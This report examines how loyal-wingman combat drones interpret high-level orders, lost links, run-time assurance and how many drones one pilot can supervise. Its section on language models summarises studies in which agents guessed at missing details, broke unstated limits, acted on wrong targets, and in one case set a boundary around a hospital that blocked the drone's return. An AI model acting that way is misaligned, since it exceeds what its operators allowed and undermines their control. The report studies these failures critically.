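On 15 July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced the first missile firing by an American loyal wingman, in which a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 at a simulated "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. In earlier tests, the aircraft first carried an inert missile so that the team could check how it handled with the extra weight and drag. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment.

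Mark Shushnar, who runs this work at Anduril, said in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the aircraft took off from Edwards and Lattice then took in a target track, a record of where a target is and how it is moving. An operator then tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired "as instructed".

A human operator authorised the shot, but neither the U.S. Air Force nor Anduril identified the operator or said whether this person was in another aircraft or on the ground. The Air Force's stated rule is that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release any weapon.

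In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programmes, said that these aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements can both be true, because a human can choose the target and set limits before the software flies to a suitable position, prepares the missile and launches it. The account doesn't make clear whether the operator approved the shot once or twice, and Shushnar's words fit either case. If "engage" was the last human input, the software chose the moment of launch, perhaps minutes later. If the operator also had to confirm just before launch, the software only had to get everything ready.

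General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the Air Force, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" after leaving the aircraft, even though the target was digital. An AIM-120 can steer by position updates sent over a data link, and it switches on its own small radar for the last part of the flight. That radar would have had nothing to detect in this case. The missile presumably followed updates about the target's position, but Wilsbach declined to say more, for security reasons.

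The track also could not have come from a radar echo, because there was nothing in the sky to produce one, so it probably came from outside the aircraft's own sensors. The test therefore shows that the software could accept a track, obey an order to attack it and launch safely, but not whether the aircraft could find a target itself or recognise a wrong one.

#### The YFQ-42A, November 2026

General Atomics' aircraft followed in November, launching an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at the Navy's China Lake range. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* describes the same gradual preparation, including checks that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The company's president stressed stealth, aerodynamics and the structural protection of the aircraft, which are advantages of the internal bay rather than the software.

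### Orders and decisions compared

The table lists the tests by date. "Not stated" means that the accounts named in the last column leave the point open.

| Test | Order | What the software decided | What humans kept | What was simulated | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two MQ-28s with an E-7A, June 2025 | A mission against an airborne target | Not stated | One operator directed all the drones | A third MQ-28 | Boeing and Australian defence department, in Kadidal |
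| MQ-20 with an F-22, October 2025 | Tasks within a set mission profile | Not stated | The pilot gave each task | Not stated | Lockheed Martin, in Smith |
| Kizilelma missile firing, late 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing reported; one missile had a physical target | Trevithick |
| MQ-28 missile firing, December 2025 | Four commands, wording not stated | Some of the steps between commands | Identifying the target; authority to engage | Nothing reported; real target drone | Boeing and Australian forces, in Air Data News and FlightGlobal |
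| Two BQM-177As, December 2025 | Defend designated patrol stations | How to respond to intruders; details not stated | The choice of stations | The F/A-18 and two enemy aircraft | US Navy, in NAVAIR |
| MQ-20 with an F-22, February 2026 | Fly patrols, change waypoints, deal with threats | "Independent decisions", not listed | The pilot gave the orders | The threats | General Atomics, in SlashGear |
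| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | "Precise commands" | Not stated | A ground operator gave the commands | Not stated | Military Times |
| YFQ-44A with Hivemind, then Lattice, February 2026 | Tasks on prepared test cards | Not stated | The team wrote the cards beforehand | Not stated | Anduril, in MilitaryLeak |
| YFQ-44A missile firing, July 2026 | Engage this target | The firing sequence, within set limits | The decision to fire | The target | U.S. Air Force; Anduril, in Breaking Defense |
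| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October 2026 | "High-level directives", not listed | How to turn them into manoeuvres | Broad tactical decisions | The combat tasks | US Air Force, in Stassis and Airforce Technology |
| Several CCAs together, October 2026 | Not stated | Formation flying and tactics; details not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Shield AI, in UA.News |
| YFQ-42A missile firing, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | General Atomics and US Air Force, in Airforce Technology |

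The column on software decisions has the least information of those about the flight itself, although it would distinguish mission autonomy from a good autopilot. Only the Navy's row includes both an order that clearly did not specify the steps and some description of the situation the drones had to respond to.

### How much the tests prove

Nearly every account of these tests comes from a company that sells the aircraft or software, or from a military service that wants money to buy them. The accounts can still be true, and several parties with different interests confirm that the MQ-28 hit its target. But sellers choose what to announce. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing to become the main supplier of mission software, so each has a reason to describe its latest flight as a first.

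The public mainly learns of failures that are too large to hide, such as the YFQ-42A's crash in April 2026, which led to a grounding and news reports. If a wingman misinterpreted an order and flew to the wrong patrol station, the pilot would correct it and nobody outside the programme would hear about it. None of the accounts in the table includes a failure rate or a record of how often a human had to step in.

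Even if every result were reported honestly, the small number of flights would limit what they show about reliability. Suppose that software has carried out the same kind of order ten times without a mistake. If its true chance of a mistake is p, the chance of ten clean flights in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about 26 per cent, so ten clean flights can't rule out a mistake in one mission out of four. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 clean flights. The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent and resemble real missions, but a demonstration usually follows a rehearsed script.

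Simulation can supply the missing runs cheaply, and it is the only sensible way to practise some things. But the programmers decide what the enemy does and how clearly the drone's sensors detect it. A target that arrives as a perfect digital track is much easier to deal with than a faint radar return that might be a business jet. In at least four rows of the table, the enemy or the target was simulated, so the software probably had cleaner information than it would have in combat.

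The move from demonstrations to exercises should provide more evidence of what loyal wingmen do on high-level orders, but it hasn't yet done so publicly. At Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific in June and July 2026, an MQ-28 flew alongside F-35s, F-15EXs and many other aircraft. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that the Air Force gained information on deploying and maintaining the drone, but doesn't describe any orders it received or decisions it made.

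A July 2026 exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was more promising. The unit that experiments with CCAs, rather than a test team, flew several sorties over a number of days, with crewed aircraft and simulated scenarios. According to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, the Air Force's Operational Test and Evaluation Center observed the exercise under a new, faster process. The center judges whether equipment works for the people who will use it, so it has less reason than a manufacturer to overstate the results. Its commander said that data from such exercises could inform fielding decisions well ahead of the normal process. The data are for the Air Force's own use.

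The hardest test so far is the Emerald Flag exercise in Florida in December 2026. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the experimental unit, had said in September that his unit had not yet used CCAs in a large-force exercise "for real". La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a plan to run a whole attack with crewed fighters, in which they and the drones would find a threat, track it, share the track, confirm that it is a valid target, and assign either a fighter or a drone to attack it. Earlier tests left out finding and identifying the target. A human would still make the assignment and authorise the attack, so even a complete success would mostly show how well the drones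 can sense targets, share tracks and follow orders.

### What an informative test report would contain

A typical sentence from the announcements is "the aircraft interpreted the pilot's directives and executed them in real time". An invented example of a more informative one is "In 30 runs of the order 'defend station A', the software met the intruder in time in 24, and the pilot stepped in four times, twice because the drone chased a decoy." It is hardly longer, but a reader can tell from it what the drone was supposed to do, how often it did it and what kind of mistake it makes. Even with 30 runs, four interventions would mean that the true rate of intervention could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 31 per cent.

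A full report would need a little more than that sentence:

- the exact orders, and the list of orders that the pilot could have given
- what the engineers and planners had fixed before take-off, including any script
- each choice that the software made, with the alternatives open to it
- every human intervention and its cause, including those by safety staff on the ground
- what was simulated, and whether the drone used its own sensors
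- the number of runs, with the failed and abandoned ones
- results for a simpler rival on the same task, such as a drone following fixed waypoints or one that a crew steers

The more advanced software would have added nothing in that test if a drone with a fixed racetrack pattern and one rule about intruders could have defended the station just as well. The flight that switched from Hivemind to Lattice had most of what such a comparison needs, because both products had the same tasks.

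The Air Force could publish a summary with the number of runs, the share that needed human help and the proportion of simulated elements without revealing much about its tactics. Nobody should expect it to publish the tactics themselves or a list of weaknesses, because an enemy who knew that a wingman chases decoys would build decoys. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the human driver took over, but there is no equivalent for loyal wingmen. The companies counted in different ways, which made the figures a poor basis for ranking them, but the reports did give outsiders something to question.

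## What happens when the order leaves something out or the link fails?

None of the public flight tests shows what a wingman does when its order leaves out something important. Every short order leaves something out, but between human pilots this rarely causes trouble. If a flight leader tells another pilot to "go and look at that ship", the pilot knows from training how close to fly and what to photograph. The pilot also knows from their shared briefing that the leader suspects smuggling and wants pictures of the deck. If there are two ships, the pilot asks which one.

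Mission autonomy has to get this knowledge from engineers and planners before take-off, or from the pilot during the flight.

### What a wingman would need to know about its pilot

In *My synthetic wingman must understand me* (2024), Hammarbäck and colleagues tried to set out what this knowledge consists of, using the same six-level framework that Prem Maben and colleagues later applied to search-and-rescue robots. Hammarbäck's team reviewed eight documents on operating uncrewed aircraft, then interviewed seven Swedish experts for an hour each: four experienced fighter pilots, a ground-station operator and two specialists in uncrewed aircraft.

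Each expert played the pilot in a story set around 2040. The country is between peace and war, and someone has seen possibly hostile vessels outside its territory. The pilot takes over a wingman from a ground station, sends it to find, identify and report the vessels, and then loses the link to it. The interviewer moved the story along while the expert drew the aircraft's movements on large sheets of paper.

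| Level | What it covers | Example from the search for vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | How the pilot understands the situation | Reconnaissance between peace and war |
| Effects | Goals | Find the vessels, and bring the aircraft home |
| Values | Priorities and limits | Acceptable risk, rules of engagement |
| Generic | Plans and standard procedures | The search plan, prepared "what if" actions |
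| Implementation | Activities and their timing | Navigating, sending pictures |
| Physical | The objects involved | Aircraft, data links, vessels, weather |

A short order covers perhaps one and a half of these rows, because it gives a goal and an area.

The experts' goals fell into three groups: achieving the mission, avoiding accidents, and protecting people, aircraft and information from an enemy. Their ranking of these depended on the situation and the commander's intent. One pilot put avoiding accidents first on a peacetime reconnaissance flight, because there are usually no deliberate threats and no vital information involved. The experts also expected the wingman to take more risks than the pilot. They wanted to be able to predict its behaviour, and said they might take control themselves if they couldn't, although they didn't want the extra work.

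The study had only seven participants, who described what they would do in one imaginary mission. They might act differently in a cockpit. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of information a wingman needs than of what most pilots want.

### Three ways to carry out an order badly

A wingman can break a limit that nobody stated. Suppose a pilot orders a survey of a box whose edge lies 3 km from a neighbouring country. The search tracks stop at the edge of the box, but at 200 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, each half-circle turn takes the wingman 4.1 km past the end of its track, so it crosses the border by 1.1 km on every turn on that side. In Saab's *what is the optimal interface between a human and a machine*, Commodore Brasseur, who worked on bringing uncrewed systems into US Navy operations in the Arabian Gulf, gives entering another state's territorial waters as an example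 of what such systems must not do.

It can also reach the stated goal in a way the pilot doesn't want. A wingman told to "keep that ship in view" might circle low over the deck, where its camera would never lose the ship. The pilot wanted to find out where the ship was going, but the crew would notice the drone and change course.

An order can also stop serving its purpose when the situation changes. Suppose a wingman is surveying a mountain road so that an aid convoy can use it in the afternoon. Snow is then forecast, so the convoy takes the coast road instead. The wingman finishes the survey, reports that the mountain road is clear and records the task as completed without a problem, even though the convoy no longer needs the survey.

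### How often language models guess

The best measurements of such failures come from language models that do office and programming tasks on a computer. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or limit. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows five of the seven versions.

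| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Kept the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Part of the limits (ambiguous) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is easy to notice because the work doesn't get done. When the limits were missing, the models finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke the limits in every run they finished. Nobody had told the models about the limits, so they weren't disobeying. The benchmark also deliberately offered tools that broke the limits, so the 4.7 per cent would probably be higher in a setting with fewer such tools.

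The models seldom asked for clarification, doing so in 26.6 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering these questions by replacing each run in which a model asked with the same system's results on complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of finished tasks rose from 13.8 to 38.0 per cent. A model has no reason to ask about a limit it doesn't know exists, and when the limits were missing, the share of runs that kept them rose only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent.

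In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on software maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. The agents acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. Among runs in which an agent acted instead of stopping or asking, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent.

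Most of the trouble came from unclear targets. When the instruction named the exact object, 68 per cent of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, but with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 9 per cent. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). They asked questions more often when the target was unclear but not when the stakes were higher, probably because an unclear target gives them an obvious question to ask and danger alone doesn't.

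*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar findings. In one, the ten models tested asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as a conversation went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them.

Drone experiments give mixed results. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim and Khor (2025) found that three of four language-model families always produced valid flight commands, but the best combination of models completed only 40 per cent of missions. A valid command can still be wrong for the mission. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a group of simulated drones given a single plain-language instruction located the incident in 95.7 per cent of 255 missions. However, finding an incident is a clear goal, and the figure doesn't measure whether the drones broke unstated limits along the way.

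### How far this applies to military software

These percentages don't measure how often a wingman would make mistakes. The companies that write CCA software haven't disclosed whether a language model interprets any orders. If the pilot picks a task from a menu and draws a box on a tablet, the software can't confuse two targets by misreading a phrase like "the old one", as an agent can. Planners also set limits before take-off, and pilots will train with the system. Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmations that a person would normally give, and they warn against using their figures to predict how systems with human checks will perform.

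Newer models alone may not solve the problem. In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models on complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on incomplete ones.

Some of these lessons also apply to systems without language models. An ordinary planner will also cross a border that isn't on its map, and it will treat a dangerous action like any other unless an engineer has programmed in a penalty for danger. Choosing orders from a menu avoids misunderstood wording but relies on defaults, which can also be wrong. A learned policy is arguably worse, because it may have no step for detecting missing information and requesting it.

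### Reading the plan back and asking questions

Pilots and air traffic controllers repeat important instructions to each other to catch mistakes. A wingman could do something similar by showing its plan before starting. The plan might be to fly five tracks in 29 minutes with the radar on, then return home when fuel drops to the reserve. Repeating "survey this box" would only show that the message had arrived, while a map of the planned flight, including the turns, would show the pilot that the route crosses the border.

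This takes the pilot's attention, and people stop looking closely at plans that are nearly always fine. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Many were no doubt harmless, but a pilot who is used to pressing "accept" could easily miss the one plan that crosses a border. A read-back also can't reveal a later change, such as the convoy taking another road.

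The wingman could instead ask only when it is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes valuing a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible meaning. Suppose that "survey the harbour" could refer to either of two harbours. If both are equally likely, H is 1 bit, and a clear answer removes all of it. If one has a probability of 95 per cent, H is only 0.29 bits, so the question is worth less.

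This measure leaves out the consequences of a wrong guess. The question is worth 0.29 bits whether going to the wrong harbour wastes half an hour or causes a diplomatic incident. Under a better rule, the software would ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting the pilot. A 5 per cent chance of wasting 30 minutes loses 1.5 minutes on average, so a ten-second question is worthwhile on a quiet flight, but it might not be when the pilot is under fire. The software therefore also needs to estimate how busy the pilot is.

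*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. In *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs.

### Boundaries and run-time assurance

Preset boundaries apply even when the software fails to detect its own uncertainty. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a system that translates a drone's plain-language orders into formulas about time. One formula requires the drone to stay outside every no-fly zone from time 0 to time 60, and the planner may only produce routes that satisfy it. On a real outdoor flight, the drone covered its search areas within the required time and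 reported a person waiting for rescue.

A check outside the planner can also enforce a boundary. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* reports 110 simulated trials in which language models received an order to fly 50 km, far beyond the permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 they tried to obey, but a separate boundary check blocked the command, and no aircraft left the area.

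Boundaries only cover limits that somebody thought of, and they can also cause problems. In the same study, one model flew the drone to a hospital and set a new boundary around the building. The drone's software then rejected every command that would have brought it home.

Run-time assurance does more than refuse commands. It combines complex mission software, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them. The mission software normally flies the aircraft. Several times a second, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over now. If the backup is about to lose that ability, it takes over, then returns control once the danger has passed. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on this principle, with a human pilot in place of the mission software.

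Suppose a wingman is flying straight at a border at 200 m/s, and its backup can only turn it away at 45 degrees of bank. The turn needs 4.1 km. Two seconds to react add 0.4 km, and a margin for navigation errors adds 0.5 km, so the backup must take over 5 km from the border. At 30 degrees of bank, the turn alone would need 7.1 km.

If the mission software was about to turn the aircraft anyway, the backup has interrupted the survey unnecessarily. A larger safety margin causes more of these interruptions. The verification also covers only the limits that the backup protects, so a wingman that stays within them can survey the wrong harbour without triggering the backup. Backups can conflict too, for example when one would climb to avoid a mountain and another would stay below an airliner's altitude, so engineers have to decide which takes priority.

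Even a simple safeguard can fail without warning. The MAVLink project's low-battery rule was meant to act when the battery fell below a quarter of full charge, written as 0.25. One type of autopilot reported the charge as a percentage, such as 77.0, so the rule would never have acted in normal use. The developers found and corrected the mistake.

### What happens when the link fails

To show that the link is working, the pilot's aircraft sends the wingman a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. A missing message usually doesn't mean the link is lost, since the wingman's own wing can block its antenna in a turn. The software therefore starts a timer and tries other antennas or radios before it declares the link lost.

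A short timer causes false alarms, while a long one delays the wingman's response to a real loss of the link. If one message in ten fails at random, declaring the link lost after three missed messages in a row would cause about six false alarms in a two-hour flight. Waiting for five would reduce that to about one in fifteen flights. Real interruptions come in bursts, so the timer probably needs to be longer than this calculation suggests. But at 200 m/s, a wingman with a 30-second timer flies 6 km before it reacts.

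When the timer runs out, the wingman follows whichever routine the planners chose for that part of the mission:

| Routine | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle at a safe point | The interruption will probably be short | It burns fuel and becomes an easy target |
| Return to base | The task is unimportant or the aircraft may be faulty | The pilot loses the wingman when it may be most useful |
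| Continue the mission | The plan is still likely to be right | The pilot can't cancel or correct it |
| Complete the last task, then leave | The current task is short and useful by itself | The result may arrive too late |

Planners can combine these, for example by having the wingman finish its current search track, circle for five minutes and then go home. US policy also bars a semi-autonomous weapon system from choosing new targets on its own in this situation.

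The aircraft has to carry the plan and a record of its progress for any of this to work. In a simulated mission of nearly 38 minutes in the MAVLink project, the program giving the orders disconnected for four minutes, but the mission continued because a separate server kept the plan. The same reasoning applies when the radio link to the aircraft fails, though that isn't what happened here. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine trials failed.

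The experts in the Hammarbäck study would all first try to restore a lost link, but they disagreed sharply about what to do if that failed. Three of the fighter pilots and the ground-station operator would let the wingman carry on, provided that it kept to its search plan, and the pilots would watch it on radar. The two specialists would end the mission and have the wingman land, or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground. The remaining fighter pilot was willing to destroy the wingman to protect the information on board.

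The pilots largely agreed about taking control from the ground station and expected a standard procedure for it. That suggests a lost link also needs a procedure agreed before take-off. The pilots said they would treat any departure from the plan as a sign of trouble, so a wingman that turns for home when its pilot expects it to continue could look faulty or captured.

When the link returns, the wingman may have a queue of old messages, and the pilot may have changed the plan during the outage. The wingman should report its position, fuel and completed tasks, and wait for confirmation before acting on any queued message.

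### Why jamming makes this harder

An enemy jams radio links where it has something to protect, so a wingman is most likely to lose contact close to danger. That is also where the situation changes fastest and an old order is most likely to be wrong. The wingman then needs more discretion than at any other time, but it can't show the pilot its plan or ask a question. Boundaries and run-time assurance still prevent certain mistakes, but they don't give the wingman new information, such as the fact that the convoy has taken the coast road.

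An enemy can also exploit a fixed routine. If wingmen always go home when they lose contact, the enemy can force them to leave just by jamming the link. If they always continue, jamming can stop the pilot from recalling one that is about to fly into a trap. Varying the routine at random would make it harder to exploit, but it would also make the wingman harder for the pilot to predict.

Planners can give the drone some discretion in advance. An order can expire at a set time or include conditions, such as "if the road is empty by 14:00, look at the coast road". Fixed roles and routes, as in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, also reduce the need for messages. All of these methods require planners to predict the important changes, and each added condition makes the order longer.

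Human pilots face the same problem when radios fail. They can rely on what they know about the mission's purpose and their leader's habits, which is roughly what the upper half of the Hammarbäck table covers.

### Why nobody can test every case

Suppose a wingman accepts 20 kinds of order and testers want to try each in 50 places, 10 kinds of weather, 30 enemy actions, 5 states of the radio link and 8 equipment conditions. That makes 12 million combinations. At one hour each, one aircraft would need about 1,370 years to fly them all. A thousand computers, each simulating flights at ten times normal speed, could finish in 50 days, but the categories are crude. "Light rain" covers many conditions, and events can happen in any order. Ten moments in a mission with five possible events at each produce nearly 10 million sequences for every combination.

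Testers therefore sample cases, most simply at random. Sharma and colleagues ran 100 trials, varying the range, position and speed of the threats, and at least one of the three aircraft got through in every trial. By the same calculation as for clean test flights, this rules out a failure rate above about 3 per cent, but not a lower one.

Another method divides the test cases into groups to make sure that rare but important ones are included. *PEACE* (2026) tested a language-controlled drone with 108 orders in eight categories, including eight orders meant to violate safety rules. It presents these tests as a way to find typical failures, not to measure reliability.

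Testers can also try every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. In the wingman example, this needs at least 1,500 tests (50 places times 30 enemy actions) instead of 12 million. It finds a fault that appears with a particular order in a particular kind of weather, but it can miss one that appears only with a particular combination of order, place and jammer. A lost-link accident could plausibly involve all three.

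Repeating the same case also matters when the software doesn't always act the same way, because one successful demonstration doesn't show that it will succeed consistently. On the incomplete instructions in *AM-Bench*, models running in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three attempts in 36.1 per cent of cases, but all three times in only 9.7 per cent, according to Huang and colleagues.

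The scoring threshold also needs checking. In the MAVLink study, a tool signalled arrival to the models once they were within 20 m of the destination, but the original scoring required 15 m. Three of the reported trials were counted as failures until the researchers changed the scoring threshold to 20 m.

All these methods sample from conditions that testers thought of, and an enemy has no reason to stay within them. Testers partly make up for this by having a team play the enemy and search for orders, places and jamming patterns that make the wingman fail. This finds weaknesses faster than random trials, but the failure rate in these tests isn't an estimate of how often the wingman would fail in service.

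## How many drones can one pilot supervise?

Reading back a plan, answering a wingman's question and catching up after a lost link all take the pilot's time. A pilot with one wingman can probably spare that time, but a pilot with four may get several questions at once while also flying a fighter.

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person gives machines goals, watches their progress and steps in when something goes wrong, while the machines do the moment-to-moment steering. Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 drones, at various levels of autonomy.

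### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run effectively the "fan-out". The usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the human then needs to bring its performance back to that level.

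If a wingman can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's time, the formula gives 90/30 + 1 = 4 wingmen. The pilot spends 30 seconds on wingman A and then 30 seconds each on B, C and D. By then A has been alone for 90 seconds and needs attention again. Four wingmen therefore take up all the pilot's time and leave none for flying the fighter.

The formula grew out of work at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* calculates fan-out as one divided by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is 30/120, or a quarter, in this example. It uses the term "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the effort is thinking, and an observer can't tell exactly when someone is thinking about a robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses the time that a robot stays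 active instead of its neglect time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), examines how a robot's autonomy and its controls together determine whether a person has time for more robots.

More autonomy doesn't always raise the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but must be instructed in formal logic, which takes so long to write that the user gains nothing. A detailed order to a wingman could have the same drawback. If giving the order takes the pilot 60 seconds instead of 30 and keeps the wingman busy for 180 seconds instead of 90, the fan-out is still four.

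The robot's ability to plan did help in *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on urban search and rescue. Participants directed a remote robot while solving puzzles as a second task. The estimated fan-out, the number of robots one person could direct at once, was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, which rounds down to two robots and one.

### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the pilot notices every problem immediately and that no two drones need help at the same time. In the example, each wingman needs attention a quarter of the time. If these moments fall at random, two or more of the four wingmen will need the pilot simultaneously about 26 per cent of the time.

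Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction also includes 30 seconds of waiting, the limit in the example falls to 90/60 + 1 = 2.5, or two whole aircraft. A drone may wait because the human is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell count the time the human spends deciding what to do as part of the interaction.

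In an experiment to measure these delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer trainees, and nine had some experience as pilots. The drones started with routes and targets, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant did an easier half-hour session with seven such events and a harder one with 13.

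On average, the drones spent 35 seconds in a queue, 82 seconds waiting for a participant to work out a solution, and 264 seconds waiting because the participant hadn't noticed a problem. Typically, a drone circled a target because the participant had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area without anyone trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

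In the harder session, counting waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help the software gave. Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages and the times in seconds would not apply directly to a wingman. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on capacity, not a forecast.

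*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the basic fan-out estimate. It used mathematics and simulations of robots surveying an area, and found that the order in which the human helps the robots affects how many one person can manage. A good order reduces queuing but doesn't help with problems nobody has noticed. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time, so the formula is best treated as a rough guide.

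### Experiments with plays and levels of help

A play, or prepared plan template, should reduce interaction time because one short call replaces a series of waypoints. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested this in three experiments with the RoboFlag simulation. Participants supervised up to eight robots that tried to capture the flag of an opponent with an equal number of robots. They used plays, individual waypoints, or both. As the title indicates, flexible delegation improved performance. But capture the flag has one fixed goal, and the participants did not have to fly an aircraft while supervising the robots.

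In 2022, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four levels of help with the same task. Each participant watched four drones look for soldiers along several desert routes, then chose a safe route for a convoy. The drones flew themselves. In the manual version, their software didn't label targets. In the other three, it missed two targets and mislabeled two others in each mission. The 41 participants in the final analysis tried all four versions in five-minute missions.

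| Version | What the software did after finding a target | Targets correctly identified | Workload (0–100) | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Left the identification to the participant | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | Suggested an identification | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled one in for the participant to confirm or change | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | Entered one, which the participant could correct later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

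Advice hardly helped, because participants still had to look at each picture and choose a label. The "consent" version gave the same suggestion and also selected the label in the menu. Workload fell by nearly seven points, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points, or roughly one target per mission.

Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent to veto, partly because one participant picked the wrong route under consent and two did under veto. That difference could easily be chance. Their better argument is that participants corrected fewer of the software's mistakes under veto.

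### What the human loses by delegating

A supervisor needs situation awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. As a fleet grows, the supervisor has to switch attention between individual drones and the mission as a whole. Many control stations make this harder by spreading information across separate camera feeds, maps and status panels.

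Software meant to help operators can also distract them. One version in the Cummings and Mitchell experiment highlighted periods when several drones would need attention and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants focused so much on fixing future problems that they overlooked current ones, and in the harder session they no longer controlled their four drones effectively. Another version armed and fired weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds, but waiting still reduced the estimated capacity by 36 per cent.

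People who get used to good advice may also stop checking it. In the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the more the software did, the more participants failed to correct its wrong labels, even though they all knew it would be wrong about one time in ten. The veto version took the least effort, which left them more time to check, but they seem to have used that time badly. Rebensky and colleagues also cite a 2004 study in which people under a high workload, as a pilot in combat is likely to be, relied on automation even when they didn't trust it.

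A pilot who has stopped following a drone can't take over as soon as they notice a problem, because they first have to work out where the drone is, what task it was attempting and why that failed. Cummings and Mitchell call this "cognitive reorientation" but could not measure it, because their software tracked the cursor, which showed which drone a participant was working on but not when the participant had understood the problem. Reorientation therefore took an unknown part of the 82 seconds that drones waited, on average, while a participant worked out a solution. A wingman flying at 200 m/s covers 12 km for every minute its pilot takes to catch up.

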